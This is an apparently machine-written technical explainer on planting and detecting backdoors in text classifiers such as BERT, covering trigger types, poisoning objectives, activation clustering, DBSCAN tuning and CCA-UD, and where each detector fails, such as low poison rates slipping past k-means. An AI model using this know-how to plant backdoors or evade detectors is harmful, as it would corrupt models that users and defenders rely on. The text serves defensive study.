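# Detecting backdoors in language models from their embeddings: clustering, spectral signatures, distance scores and how they fail

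## How backdoors are planted in text models, and what embeddings can reveal

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, and the model otherwise works as its users expect. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor could sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any message that contains a particular odd word. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger can be a small patch of pixels, and turned to text models around 2019.

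*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes backdoor attacks from ordinary data poisoning and adversarial examples. Ordinary data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy in general, so testing on held-out data tends to expose it. An adversarial example changes only the input, after training, and the change differs from text to text. A backdoor leaves general accuracy intact, and one prepared change triggers it on almost any input. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can therefore test the model for a long time without finding anything wrong.

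One family of defences therefore uses the model's embeddings, the vectors it computes to represent each text. Embeddings of texts that contain the trigger often lie apart from those of clean texts, and these methods all depend on how reliable that gap is.

### One odd word in a film review

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, sorts IMDB film reviews into negative and positive. The trigger is "mn", a string that hardly any genuine review contains. In an attack of this kind, the attacker takes some negative reviews, inserts "mn" and changes their label to "positive". "Positive" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. Each altered review is a poisoned sample, and the share of poisoned samples in the data is the poison rate, p.

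Training then runs as usual. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write what it minimises as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} L(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x^*,\,y_t)\in D_p} L(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_t)$$

f(x; θ) is the prediction of a model with weights θ, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. D_c holds the clean samples and D_p the poisoned ones, which all have the target label y_t. The first sum trains the model to classify sentiment as usual, and the second trains it to predict "positive" whenever "mn" is present. These two objectives barely conflict, since clean reviews don't contain "mn".

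Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to include the trigger word in a text to activate the backdoor. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, gives an example from a similar attack whose trigger was "screenplay". The classifier rated a review that called a film "graceless and devoid of merit" negative, with 91% confidence. With "screenplay" inserted before "merit", it rated the review positive, with 95% confidence. A text like the second one is called a triggered input when it is given to a model in use.

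### Kinds of trigger, and two ways to label

The crudest trigger is a rare word. A fixed sentence also works, and an early attack inserted "I watched this 3D movie" at random places in reviews. Both kinds of trigger add text that doesn't fit the words around it.

*Hidden Killer* uses a syntax trigger, a sentence pattern in which a subordinate clause comes before the main clause. A paraphrasing model rewrites each text to fit the pattern, so "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". No single word identifies the trigger. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the style of the whole text instead. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives the Bible and poetry as typical styles. Style is irrelevant to most classification tasks, so the model can learn to link a style to a label without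 changing how it classifies other texts.

Newer triggers are even more abstract, such as an emotional tone or a claim the text makes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, argue that a trigger is now better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, still test on the older word, sentence and syntax triggers, now also with models of about seven billion parameters.

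Making a backdoor trigger less noticeable can change the meaning of the text. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, measured four attacks on SST-2, a standard set of short film-review sentences. Rare words raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, by 413 points on average. Syntax paraphrases lowered it by 167, making the poisoned samples more predictable than the originals. But similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where 100 is identical, was 93 for rare words, 66 for syntax and 59 for style, so some rewritten reviews may no longer mean the same thing.

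The attacker also has to decide whether to change labels. Changing a negative review's label to "positive" is dirty-label poisoning, and a person who reads the review can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so an audit of the labels finds no errors. Cui and colleagues confirmed that this attack is weaker, probably because the review's own words already account for its label and the model relies less on the trigger during training. For the same reason, a clean-label attack may leave a fainter mark in the embeddings.

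### Four numbers

Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean reviews, 500 of them negative, and the backdoored classifier labels 910 correctly. Its clean accuracy (CACC) is 91%. The tester then adds the trigger to the negative reviews, and the classifier labels 490 of them positive, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The ASR excludes positive reviews because the classifier would label them positive anyway.

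Next the tester puts a detector in front of the classifier. It flags 50 of the 1,000 clean reviews, a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%, and misses 20 of the 500 triggered inputs, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 4%. Only those 20 can still succeed, so the ASR with the detector in place is at most 4%. A stricter threshold would lower the FAR and raise the FRR. Studies of live screening often count only inputs to which the classifier gives the label worth protecting, such as "not spam", so their rates cover a narrower set of inputs than the rates in this example.

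For a filter on training data, it is harder to judge safety from the FAR. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences. At p = 0.1, 692 of them are poisoned, and a filter with a FAR of 4% leaves about 28 of those in place. The defender can learn whether 28 are enough to plant the backdoor only by training a model and measuring its ASR.

Even a perfect filter would also not bring the ASR to zero. When Cui and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with every poisoned sample removed, the model still assigned the target label to 12% of inputs with the rare word and 32% of inputs with the syntax trigger. Some of these are ordinary mistakes, and others come from awkward or altered wording. A defence that lowers the ASR of a syntax attack to about 30% therefore works nearly as well as a perfect filter.

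### What the defender gets to inspect

What a defence can look at depends on what the attacker released. Cui and colleagues distinguish three scenarios.

| The attacker releases | The defender holds | The defence can |
|---|---|---|
| a dataset | every training text, poisoned ones included, and control of training | filter the data before the final training run, or screen live inputs |
| a pre-trained model | the weights, and clean data for the defender's own task | screen live inputs |
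| a fine-tuned model | the weights, and usually a small clean test set | screen live inputs |

A defender who has the poisoned dataset is in a strong position because it contains every poisoned sample. The defender can train a model on it just to obtain embeddings, discard the samples that look wrong and train again. Someone who downloads a finished model never sees those samples. Chen and colleagues assume that the user lacks the original training data but has a small set of clean texts, and must judge each new input as it arrives.

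Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor in downloaded weights can survive the user's own fine-tuning. How well it survives varies a lot. Cui and colleagues took models that attackers had poisoned on SST-2 and fine-tuned them on clean data from IMDB, a larger set of much longer reviews. The ASR of one attack fell from 100% to 17%, while that of another fell only from 97% to 93%. When they fine-tuned models poisoned on IMDB on clean SST-2 data, all six attacks kept an ASR of 70% or more.

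Li and colleagues add two entry points that matter for current models: adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share online, and commercial services that fine-tune a model on uploaded data. Someone who downloads an adapter is in much the same position as the user of a poisoned fine-tuned model, but the operator of a fine-tuning service sees the uploaded texts and could filter them. Every embedding defence needs access to the model's internal vectors, so a customer who sees only a closed model's answers cannot use one.

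### Screening without embeddings

The usual baselines are three defences that don't use embeddings. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deletes each word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity by more than a set threshold. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts STRIP from images to text. The text version replaces some of the words in many copies of an input and flags the input if the predictions hardly vary. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) inserts a word tuned to lower the model's confidence on clean texts and flags any input on which the confidence barely changes.

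These defenses do poorly against triggers other than inserted words. When Cui and colleagues screened live inputs to BERT on SST-2, ONION cut the ASR of a rare-word attack from 100% to about 21% but left the syntax attack at 93%. STRIP left all four attacks above 78%. RAP reduced the syntax attack to 32%, but it rejected so many clean texts that accuracy on a model with no backdoor fell to 46%. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found the same weakness in recent language models, where ONION left the ASR of an emotional-style trigger on news classification between 98% and 100%. When the trigger is the style of the whole text, there is no odd word to delete. The main reason to look for backdoors in embeddings is that an embedding reflects the whole text.

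### Why a trigger shows up in the embedding

BERT's base version passes a text through 12 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Defences usually take the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, called the CLS vector, as the embedding of the whole text. The classifier predicts the label from the last layer's CLS vector, so training on sentiment moves the embeddings of negative and positive reviews into separate regions that a simple boundary can divide.

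The network has to place a negative review containing "mn" on the positive side of that boundary, despite the review's other words. Those words vary across the poisoned samples, and in a dirty-label attack they point away from the assigned label, so only the trigger predicts the label every time. The penalty falls fastest when the network amplifies the trigger's contribution until it outweighs everything else. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) suggests this as one explanation for the gap. It also suggests that the network may learn a separate shortcut rule for poisoned samples that ignores their meaning. In either case, the embeddings of the poisoned samples come to share one large component, and the differences between them become small in comparison.

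There is good evidence that the trigger alone determines a backdoored model's output. Yang and colleagues added the trigger "cf" to 200-word inputs made of random words, and a backdoored sentiment model classified over 99% of them as positive. In tests of the ONION filter, the attack also succeeded on every input where the filter failed to delete a trigger word, however many ordinary words it had removed.

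The effect of poisoning is visible in plots of the embeddings. Cui and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with a rare-word trigger and found that the poisoned samples formed their own cluster, away from both classes. This led them to develop a clustering filter called CUBE. Chen and colleagues saw a similar separation for inputs containing the trigger "mn".

### Separation is an assumption

Latent separability is the idea that poisoned and clean samples occupy different regions of embedding space. Usually this means that the class with the target label splits into two clusters, one clean and one poisoned, while every other class stays in one cluster. Many detectors depend on this separation, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it, because both sums in the formula penalise wrong outputs and not the positions of the vectors. The separation is a by-product of the easiest way to fit the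 data.

How well embeddings reveal a backdoor also depends on the layer. Chen and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 in six ways and measured, at each layer, how often a random clean text lies closer to known clean data than a random triggered one does. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Every attack scored above 99% in at least one layer, but which layer varied by attack. The plain rare-word attack scored 54% at layer 1 and 100% from layer 7 to layer 11. RIPPLES, which Kurita and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning, reached 99% at layer 6 but dropped to 52% at layer 12, so a defender who checked only that final layer would have done little better than chance.

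In image classifiers, too, the separation between clean and poisoned samples varies by attack and layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted both kinds of sample at several depths with p = 0.1. For one patch-based attack, the separation was clear in shallow and middle layers and faded in deeper ones. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, most layers showed no clear separation. Neither attack was designed to hide in the embeddings. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can try to suppress the separation.

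## Activation clustering: splitting each class into two groups

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used latent separability to filter training data. (This is not the Chen group that measured BERT's layers.) Their method, activation clustering, needs no clean reference data, unlike most earlier defences. In the review examples below, the target label is usually "negative", so the poisoned samples are positive reviews labelled negative.

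The original tests used small networks and obvious triggers, so their near-perfect scores are mostly of historical interest. Later filters keep most of the procedure's steps, so it is still worth knowing in detail.

### From training data to two groups

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, including the poisoned samples. The defender then runs every training sample through the model and records the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers the network computes just before its output. These activations serve as the embedding. On images of handwritten digits, using the last layer alone worked better than using all the layers together, but the RIPPLES attack on BERT showed that the last layer doesn't suit every model.

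Next the defender sorts the embeddings by label and analyzes each class separately. Otherwise the large gap between positive and negative reviews would hide the smaller gap between clean and poisoned samples.

The vectors are still too long to cluster well, because in very many dimensions the distances between points become so similar that they do little to distinguish near points from far ones. Chen and colleagues therefore compressed each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. Using 6 or 14 numbers instead gave about the same results.

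The last step before any judgement is k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with k = 2. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, gives its objective, which for two groups is:

$$\min_{S_1,\,S_2}\; \sum_{x\in S_1}\lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{x\in S_2}\lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2$$

S₁ and S₂ are the groups, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. The algorithm starts with two initial centres and assigns each point to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Chen and colleagues also tried DBSCAN and two other clustering methods, but k-means performed best in speed and accuracy.

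### Deciding whether a group is poison

K-means splits each class into two groups even if the class contains no poisoned examples, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either group is poisoned. The 2018 paper tests three such rules.

**Relative size.** In the paper's experiments, k-means put over 99% of the poisoned samples in a different group from the clean ones, so a class with 10% of its samples poisoned (p = 0.1) split roughly 10 to 90. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could poison at most 15% of a class would flag any group with less than 15% of the class's samples. This rule takes little compute, but no single cut-off worked for every class. One poisoned class of traffic signs split 29 to 71, and one clean class of digits split 30 to 70.

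**Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups describe the data. For one sample, scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* computes

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,\,b)}$$

where a is the sample's average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A review with a = 2 and b = 5 scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The class's score is the average over all its samples and lies between −1 and 1. A high average means two distinct groups, and the defender then treats the smaller one as poison.

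Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. All ten of their clean classes scored 0.11 or less, and seven of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more. The other three are harder to tell apart from clean data. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

To test a suspicious group, the defender removes it, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses that model to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number of removed samples that the new model assigns to their given label, and m the number it assigns to the most common other label. If l/m is below 1, the defender treats the group as poisoned. For example, if the poisoned samples are good reviews labeled negative, a model trained without them doesn't learn to associate the trigger with the negative label, so it classifies them as positive.

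This rule, which the paper calls exclusionary reclassification, gave by far the clearest results. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. It also identifies the class the poisoned samples came from. However, it requires an extra training run and only works if the poisoned samples have false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned reviews belong to the class they are labeled with, so the new model would probably assign them the same label and the rule would treat them as clean.

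### The film-review test

The paper's only text experiment used a convolutional network, a model that detects short word patterns, to classify Rotten Tomatoes reviews by sentiment. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews, relabeled them "negative" and put them in the training set. Poisoned samples made up about 10% of the negative class.

The two groups matched the clean and poisoned reviews exactly, for a FAR and an FRR of zero. All three rules gave the right answer on the negative class:

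| Measure | With poison | Without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 9% and 91% | 44% and 56% |
| Silhouette score | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Retraining score, l/m | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Chen and colleagues also wanted a person to be able to check the result without reading thousands of reviews, so they ran a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, on each group. The topics for the larger group, with 4,798 reviews, included words such as "bad" and "dull". The smaller group, with 479 reviews, had two topics. Both began with the trigger, "travelerthehors", and between them they included "good", "fun" and "funni" (the software cuts off word endings). One review in this group called its film the "best indie of the year", although the class was supposed to contain only negative reviews.

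A defender who has found the poisoned samples can delete them and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. On the digits, continuing with corrected labels took 14 passes over the repaired samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

This test was easy because the trigger was a made-up word in a fixed position, which a search for unusually frequent strings would probably have found too. The image experiments are better evidence that the embeddings matter. At p = 0.1, Chen and colleagues got nearly 100% accuracy when they clustered activations but 59% when they clustered the raw digit images, so most of the separation came from what the network had learned.

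### A later version for text

*RobustNLP* (Omar, 2023) applied k-means to three text models: BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. The data were Yelp reviews, film reviews and news articles. Reported detection accuracy was highest for BERT on every dataset, peaking at 92.6% on Yelp, and lowest for the LSTM, which reached 65.8% on news.

These figures need caution because it is unclear which algorithm produced them. The paper describes k-means as a density-based algorithm and gives it the parameters of DBSCAN, while the caption of its results table names a third method, LOF. The conclusion also cites an F1 score (a combined measure of missed poison and false alarms) of 94.8, which appears in none of the tables. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of such a filter, because if a tenth of the samples are poisoned, a filter that flags nothing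 is 90% accurate.

Both text studies attached a fixed, odd signature to the reviews. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested poisoned samples with no trigger, which paired an ordinary description of a programming task with working but insecure code. This is not a backdoor in the strict sense, but it tests whether the method depends on a trigger. Activation clustering failed to separate the poisoned samples in three code-writing models, because those samples shared no feature that could pull their embeddings together.

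Even when triggers were present, activation clustering did poorly in later comparisons on text, speech models and models that reason in internal vectors. Attackers who know about it can also evade it. Many of these problems arise because the method looks for exactly two groups.

### Clean classes split too

K-means splits a class into two groups even when the class contains no poison. The simplest decision rule can then discard many clean examples. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, an open-source version of the method, the "smaller" option treats the group with fewer members as poison. It would discard 44% of the clean negative reviews above, which split 44 to 56.

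Limiting the size of the flagged group can reduce false alarms. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, flagged the smaller group only if it held at most 35% of its class. On clean data from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, this prevented false alarms in three of five runs. In the other two, the filter still flagged about 3% of all images.

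Because of the limit, the filter can miss poison that makes up a large share of a class. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the dataset, the filter flagged nothing in any run, although the backdoor had an ASR of 97%. The likely reason is that half of the target class was poison, well above the 35% limit. Each class has 5,000 photographs, and 10% of the dataset is another 5,000, all relabelled as that one class. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, the share was 2,500 out of 7,500, or 33%, and the filter caught 96% of the poisoned images. The filter is designed for poison that is a clear minority of the class. To exceed that share, an attacker has to put so many false labels in one class that a quick manual check would probably reveal them.

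### Two topics can look like poison

If a quarter of the positive reviews discuss documentaries and the rest discuss dramas, k-means may well split the class by genre, and a defender who allows for p up to 0.3 would then flag the documentary reviews. Retraining would probably clear them, because a model trained on drama reviews can still recognise most praise, but the rules that need less computation don't include this check.

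Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with other digits and still got 99.9% accuracy. They reason that the network kept 7s and 8s close together because it never had to distinguish them, but it did have to distinguish both from the digits used as poison.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) tested the method on attacks where the poisoned images were few and lay close to the clean ones. K-means tended to split the class along its natural variation rather than separate poisoned images from clean ones, and for many of the attacks it wrongly flagged close to 50% of the clean images. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the method works when the poisoned samples lie further from the clean samples than the clean samples lie from each other, after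 accounting for the number of each. Text may be harder, since a pre-trained model such as BERT has already learned to distinguish topics before it is trained on any labelled reviews.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the two groups are, so it can't show whether a backdoor caused the separation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained triggered ones. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets had some of the highest scores.

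### Small groups disappear

K-means also tends to miss poison that makes up a very small share of a class. He shows why by rewriting the objective. For two groups of sizes N₁ and N₂, minimising the distances within the groups is the same as maximising

$$N_1 N_2\,\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$$

The product N₁N₂ is largest when the groups are equal. With 1,000 samples, an even split gives 250,000, while a 20/980 split gives only 19,600. A small group therefore has to lie very far from the other group to make up for its size.

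Suppose a class has 1,000 reviews, 20 of them poisoned, and each embedding is a single number. Half of the clean reviews cover one topic and sit at 0, the other half cover another topic and sit at 2, and the poisoned reviews sit at 7. The best k-means split is the one with the highest score, which is the product of the two group sizes and the squared distance between their means. The clean reviews have a mean of 1, so separating them from the poison scores 20 × 980 × 6² = 705,600. Separating the topics puts the poison with the reviews at 2, which gives groups of 490 and 510 with means of 0 and about 2.2. This scores about 1,205,000, so the best split separates the topics instead of isolating the poison.

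| Poisoned reviews | Score for separating the poison | Score for separating the topics | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (p = 0.02) | 705,600 | 1,205,000 | topics |
| 40 (p = 0.04) | 1,382,000 | 1,419,000 | topics |
| 50 (p = 0.05) | 1,710,000 | 1,529,000 | poison |
| 100 (p = 0.1) | 3,240,000 | 2,095,000 | poison |

At p = 0.02 the two groups are almost equal in size, so the class counts as clean under the relative-size rule and every poisoned review stays in the data. The poisoned reviews are as far from the clean ones as they are at p = 0.1, where the same method finds all of them.

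K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, but Roth and Amor point out in *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* that no theorem requires this, and that running the algorithm from several starting points can recover small groups it missed at first. Restarting helps when the split the defender wants is also the one with the best score. In the example with 20 poisoned reviews, it would make things worse. A run that happened to start near 7 could isolate the poison, but the algorithm would then compare its runs and keep the split by topic, because that split scores better.

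The 2018 tests didn't cover this range, since their lowest poison rate was 10% of a class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor at that rate or below. Other attacks need far less poison, and *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) notes that very small poison rates are common in practice when attackers change labels. A rate that is low for the whole dataset can also be much higher within the target class. Tamang's filter found 92% of the poison when the poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10, but those 500 images were about 9% of the class that received them.

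## Density clustering, DBSCAN's epsilon and the CUBE filter

Density clustering avoids two limits of k-means, which needs the number of clusters fixed in advance and tends to lose small ones. It looks for regions where points lie close together with emptier space around them, so the number of clusters depends on the data, and a cluster of 20 points can exist beside one of 980. It can also assign some points to no cluster. But the defender has to decide what to do with those points, and how close together points must lie to form a cluster.

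### How DBSCAN forms clusters

The standard algorithm, DBSCAN, dates from 1996 and has two parameters. Epsilon (ε) is a radius, and two points count as neighbours if they lie no further apart than this. The other parameter is a minimum count, which scikit-learn calls min_samples and most research papers call minPts. Schubert, Sander and colleagues (2017), in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, distinguish three kinds of point:

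- A core point has at least min_samples points within ε, counting itself.
- A border point has fewer than that but lies within ε of a core point.
- A noise point is neither, and belongs to no cluster.

DBSCAN starts a cluster at one core point and adds all its neighbours. If any of those are also core points, it adds their neighbours too, and continues until there are none left to add. Border points join a cluster but don't extend it. Two points can therefore be far apart and still share a cluster, as long as a chain of core points connects them with no step longer than ε.

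### Fourteen reviews on a line

Suppose each embedding is a single number and one class has 14 reviews. Ten clean reviews are at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, and four poisoned reviews are at 3.50, 3.55, 3.60 and 3.65. The defender sets min_samples to 3.

At ε = 0.4, every clean review except the two at the ends has a neighbour on each side. Each of these reviews therefore has three points within ε, counting itself, which makes it a core point. The reviews at 0 and 2.7 have only one neighbour each, but that neighbour is a core point, so they join the cluster as border points. The four poisoned reviews all lie within 0.15 of each other and form a second cluster. The gap between 2.7 and 3.50 is 0.8, which is larger than ε, so DBSCAN separates the clean reviews from the poisoned ones, as the defender wants.

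At ε = 0.12, all ten clean reviews become noise, because none has another review closer than 0.3. The poisoned reviews are still close enough to form a cluster, the only one in the class. At ε = 0.9, the radius spans the gap between the two groups, and all 14 reviews merge into one cluster.

| Radius | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | all 14 reviews are noise |
| 0.05 to just under 0.3 | the poison is the only cluster, and all clean reviews are noise |
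| 0.3 to just under 0.8 | two clusters, one clean and one poisoned |
| 0.8 or more | one cluster of 14 |

Setting the radius too small can be worse than setting it too large, which only makes the filter useless. At ε = 0.12, a filter that keeps clusters and discards noise would delete every clean review, and the next model would be trained on the poisoned ones.

### What to do with noise points

If the poisoned reviews are instead 0.5 apart, at 3.50, 4.00, 4.50 and 5.00, and ε stays at 0.4, the clean cluster doesn't change, but no poisoned review has a neighbour any more, so all four become noise. A filter that discards noise still removes exactly the four poisoned reviews, but one that removes only suspicious clusters leaves them all in the data.

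In this case, any radius from 0.5 to just under 0.8 would make the poisoned reviews a cluster again. If the poisoned reviews were 0.9 apart, no radius would work, because any radius wide enough to link them to each other would also link them to the clean reviews.

Discarding noise can also remove genuine reviews that are unusually long, sarcastic or off-topic, and a classifier may need those examples to handle similar texts later.

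### Choosing epsilon

When distances have a real-world meaning, an expert can use it to choose ε. Schubert and colleagues give the example of GPS locations, where places within a kilometre might count as neighbours. Distances between embeddings have no such meaning, so the defender has to estimate ε from the data.

Defenders usually choose ε with a k-distance plot. They measure the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, then plot these distances from largest to smallest. Here k is min_samples minus one, because min_samples includes the point itself. Isolated points form a steep drop on the left of the plot, and points inside clusters form a flatter stretch on the right. The distance at the bend between them is a candidate for ε.

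In the original example k is 2. The sorted distances are 0.6 for the two clean reviews at the ends, 0.3 for the other eight, then 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for the poisoned reviews. Setting ε just above the long flat stretch at 0.3 gives the right clusters. But the curve drops again from 0.3 to 0.1, and a defender who mistakes that drop for the bend gets the poison-only cluster. Schubert and colleagues advise making ε as small as possible, which is sensible for ordinary data analysis but risky here because poisoned samples with a shared trigger are often the most tightly packed points in the class.

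Plots of real data can also be hard to read. Schubert and colleagues saw no clear bend at first in the plot for one public dataset. Zooming in narrowed the choice of epsilon to between 500 and 2,000, still a fourfold range.

Another approach is to try several radii and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. In the example, the score doesn't distinguish the good radius from the bad one. At ε = 0.4, the clean and poisoned reviews form two clusters, with a score of about 0.57. At ε = 0.12, a program that treats all noise points as one group gets the same two groups and the same score. If the program leaves the noise out, only one cluster remains, so the score is undefined.

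Two simple checks can also reveal a bad result. Schubert and colleagues expect 1% to 30% of points to be noise, and they recommend a smaller radius or a different method if one cluster holds more than 20% to 50% of the clustered points. The noise check is useful to a defender. At ε = 0.12, for example, 71% of the reviews are noise, far above the expected range. The cluster-size check is less useful because a defender expects most of a class to be clean and close together. At ε = 0.4, the largest cluster holds 71% of the reviews, so the check flags a correct result.

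The min_samples parameter is easier to set, and Schubert and colleagues note that it often makes little difference. The default is 4 for two-dimensional data, and a common rule is twice the number of dimensions. For BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, that rule would give 1,536, so the 692 poisoned samples in SST-2 at p = 0.1 would be too few to form a cluster of their own, however tightly packed. A defender who follows the rule therefore has to reduce the number of dimensions first.

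### One radius for uneven data

Epsilon (ε) and min_samples together set one minimum density for the whole dataset. According to Schubert and Gertz, this assumes that connected regions of similar density belong to the same cluster. Text often doesn't fit that assumption. Suppose a class contains many short, similar reviews that sit 0.1 apart, and some long, varied ones that sit 0.6 apart. The poisoned reviews are also 0.1 apart, and the nearest short review is 0.4 away. ε has to be at least 0.6 to keep the long reviews from becoming noise, but below 0.4 to keep the poisoned reviews separate from the short ones, so no single value works.

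DBSCAN's clusters can vary widely with ε, and a value that is too high merges groups that should stay separate. *AutoSCAN* is a proposed method that aims to address this by setting DBSCAN's parameters automatically.

### Why high dimensions make the radius harder to set

Schubert and colleagues warn that ε becomes hard to choose in high-dimensional data, because distances lose contrast. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. If each of an embedding's d numbers varies independently and follows a standard bell curve, the typical distance between two points is about

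$$\sqrt{2d}$$

and the standard deviation of that distance stays close to 1, however large d is. In two dimensions, the average distance is about 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.9, so some pairs are several times closer than others. In 768 dimensions, the average is about 39 and the standard deviation is still about 1. With a few thousand points, a radius of 35 would leave almost every point without a neighbour, while a radius of 42 would make almost every pair of points neighbours.

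This also makes a trigger harder to detect from distances. Suppose the trigger moves every poisoned sample 10 units in one direction, ten times the normal variation along it. The typical distance between a clean and a poisoned sample rises only from 39.2 to 40.4. The groups are perfectly separable along that direction, but most of the distance between samples comes from variation in the other 767.

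Real embeddings are less extreme, because their numbers are correlated and the data effectively vary in far fewer than 768 directions. Still, backdoor filters usually compress the embeddings before clustering them. Many use UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close together. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the gap between two clusters after compression is a poor measure of how far apart they were before.

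### CCA-UD: testing what a cluster does to the classifier

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* presents CCA-UD, a method for image classifiers that combines DBSCAN with a test of each cluster. The defender trains a model on the suspect data. Then, for each class, the defender compresses the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and runs DBSCAN with min_samples = 20 and ε = 0.8. Any points that DBSCAN labels as noise are added to the set of suspected poison without further testing.

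For every cluster, the defender then returns to the full embeddings and computes

$$\beta = \mu_{\text{cluster}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}$$

μ_cluster is the cluster's centroid, the average of its embeddings, and μ_clean is the average embedding of known clean samples from the same class. β should be small or at least harmless if the cluster is clean, and should contain the part of the embedding that the trigger produces if the cluster is poisoned. The defender adds β to the embeddings of clean samples from the other classes and classifies the results with the last part of the model. If enough of them change to the class under inspection, the defender treats the whole cluster as poisoned.

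This test addresses two weaknesses of activation clustering. A clean class can split into several clusters without causing false alarms, because a separate topic or style doesn't usually make the model change its answer. The test can also find clean-label poison, since it measures the trigger's effect and doesn't depend on wrong labels. But the defender needs a small set of clean samples from every class, which activation clustering doesn't require.

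The developers compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with a small square as the trigger and false labels on the poisoned images. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each method caught.

| p within the target class | Activation clustering | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0% | 90.8% |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.096 | 39.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.186 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.359 | 0% | 100% |
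| 0.55 | 0% | 100% |

Activation clustering works only in the middle of this range, because k-means misses small groups of poisoned examples and the size rule treats large ones as clean. CCA-UD's false rejection rate on the target class was about 5% at every poisoning rate, the level its developers aimed for when they set the threshold.

Few clean-label attacks on the digits worked, but CCA-UD caught at least 95% of the poisoned samples in those that did. In a face-recognition test, where photographs of one person vary a lot and clean classes often split into several clusters, it caught 98.8% of the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms.

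An early version of the paper tested the filter at different values of ε, with embeddings compressed to ten dimensions and min_samples = 20. The filter caught all the poisoned samples at ε values from 0.6 to 3, but only half at 0.4 and 5% at 0.2. At 10, each class became a single cluster and the filter flagged the entire target class, including clean samples.

At ε = 0.2, DBSCAN classed about 40% of the target class as noise, far more than the filter flagged, so this version can't have counted noise as poison. Counting it would not have fixed the filter, because at the same radius DBSCAN classed 88% of the samples in a poison-free dataset as noise. The current version's rule is safe only when ε is large enough to leave very few noise points.

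All of these tests used images, and the developers left other kinds of data to future work. Sentiment analysis might be harder for the centroid test. If a clean cluster contains the most enthusiastic positive reviews, its difference from the average positive review could itself push mildly negative reviews over the boundary.

### HDBSCAN: clusters without a fixed radius

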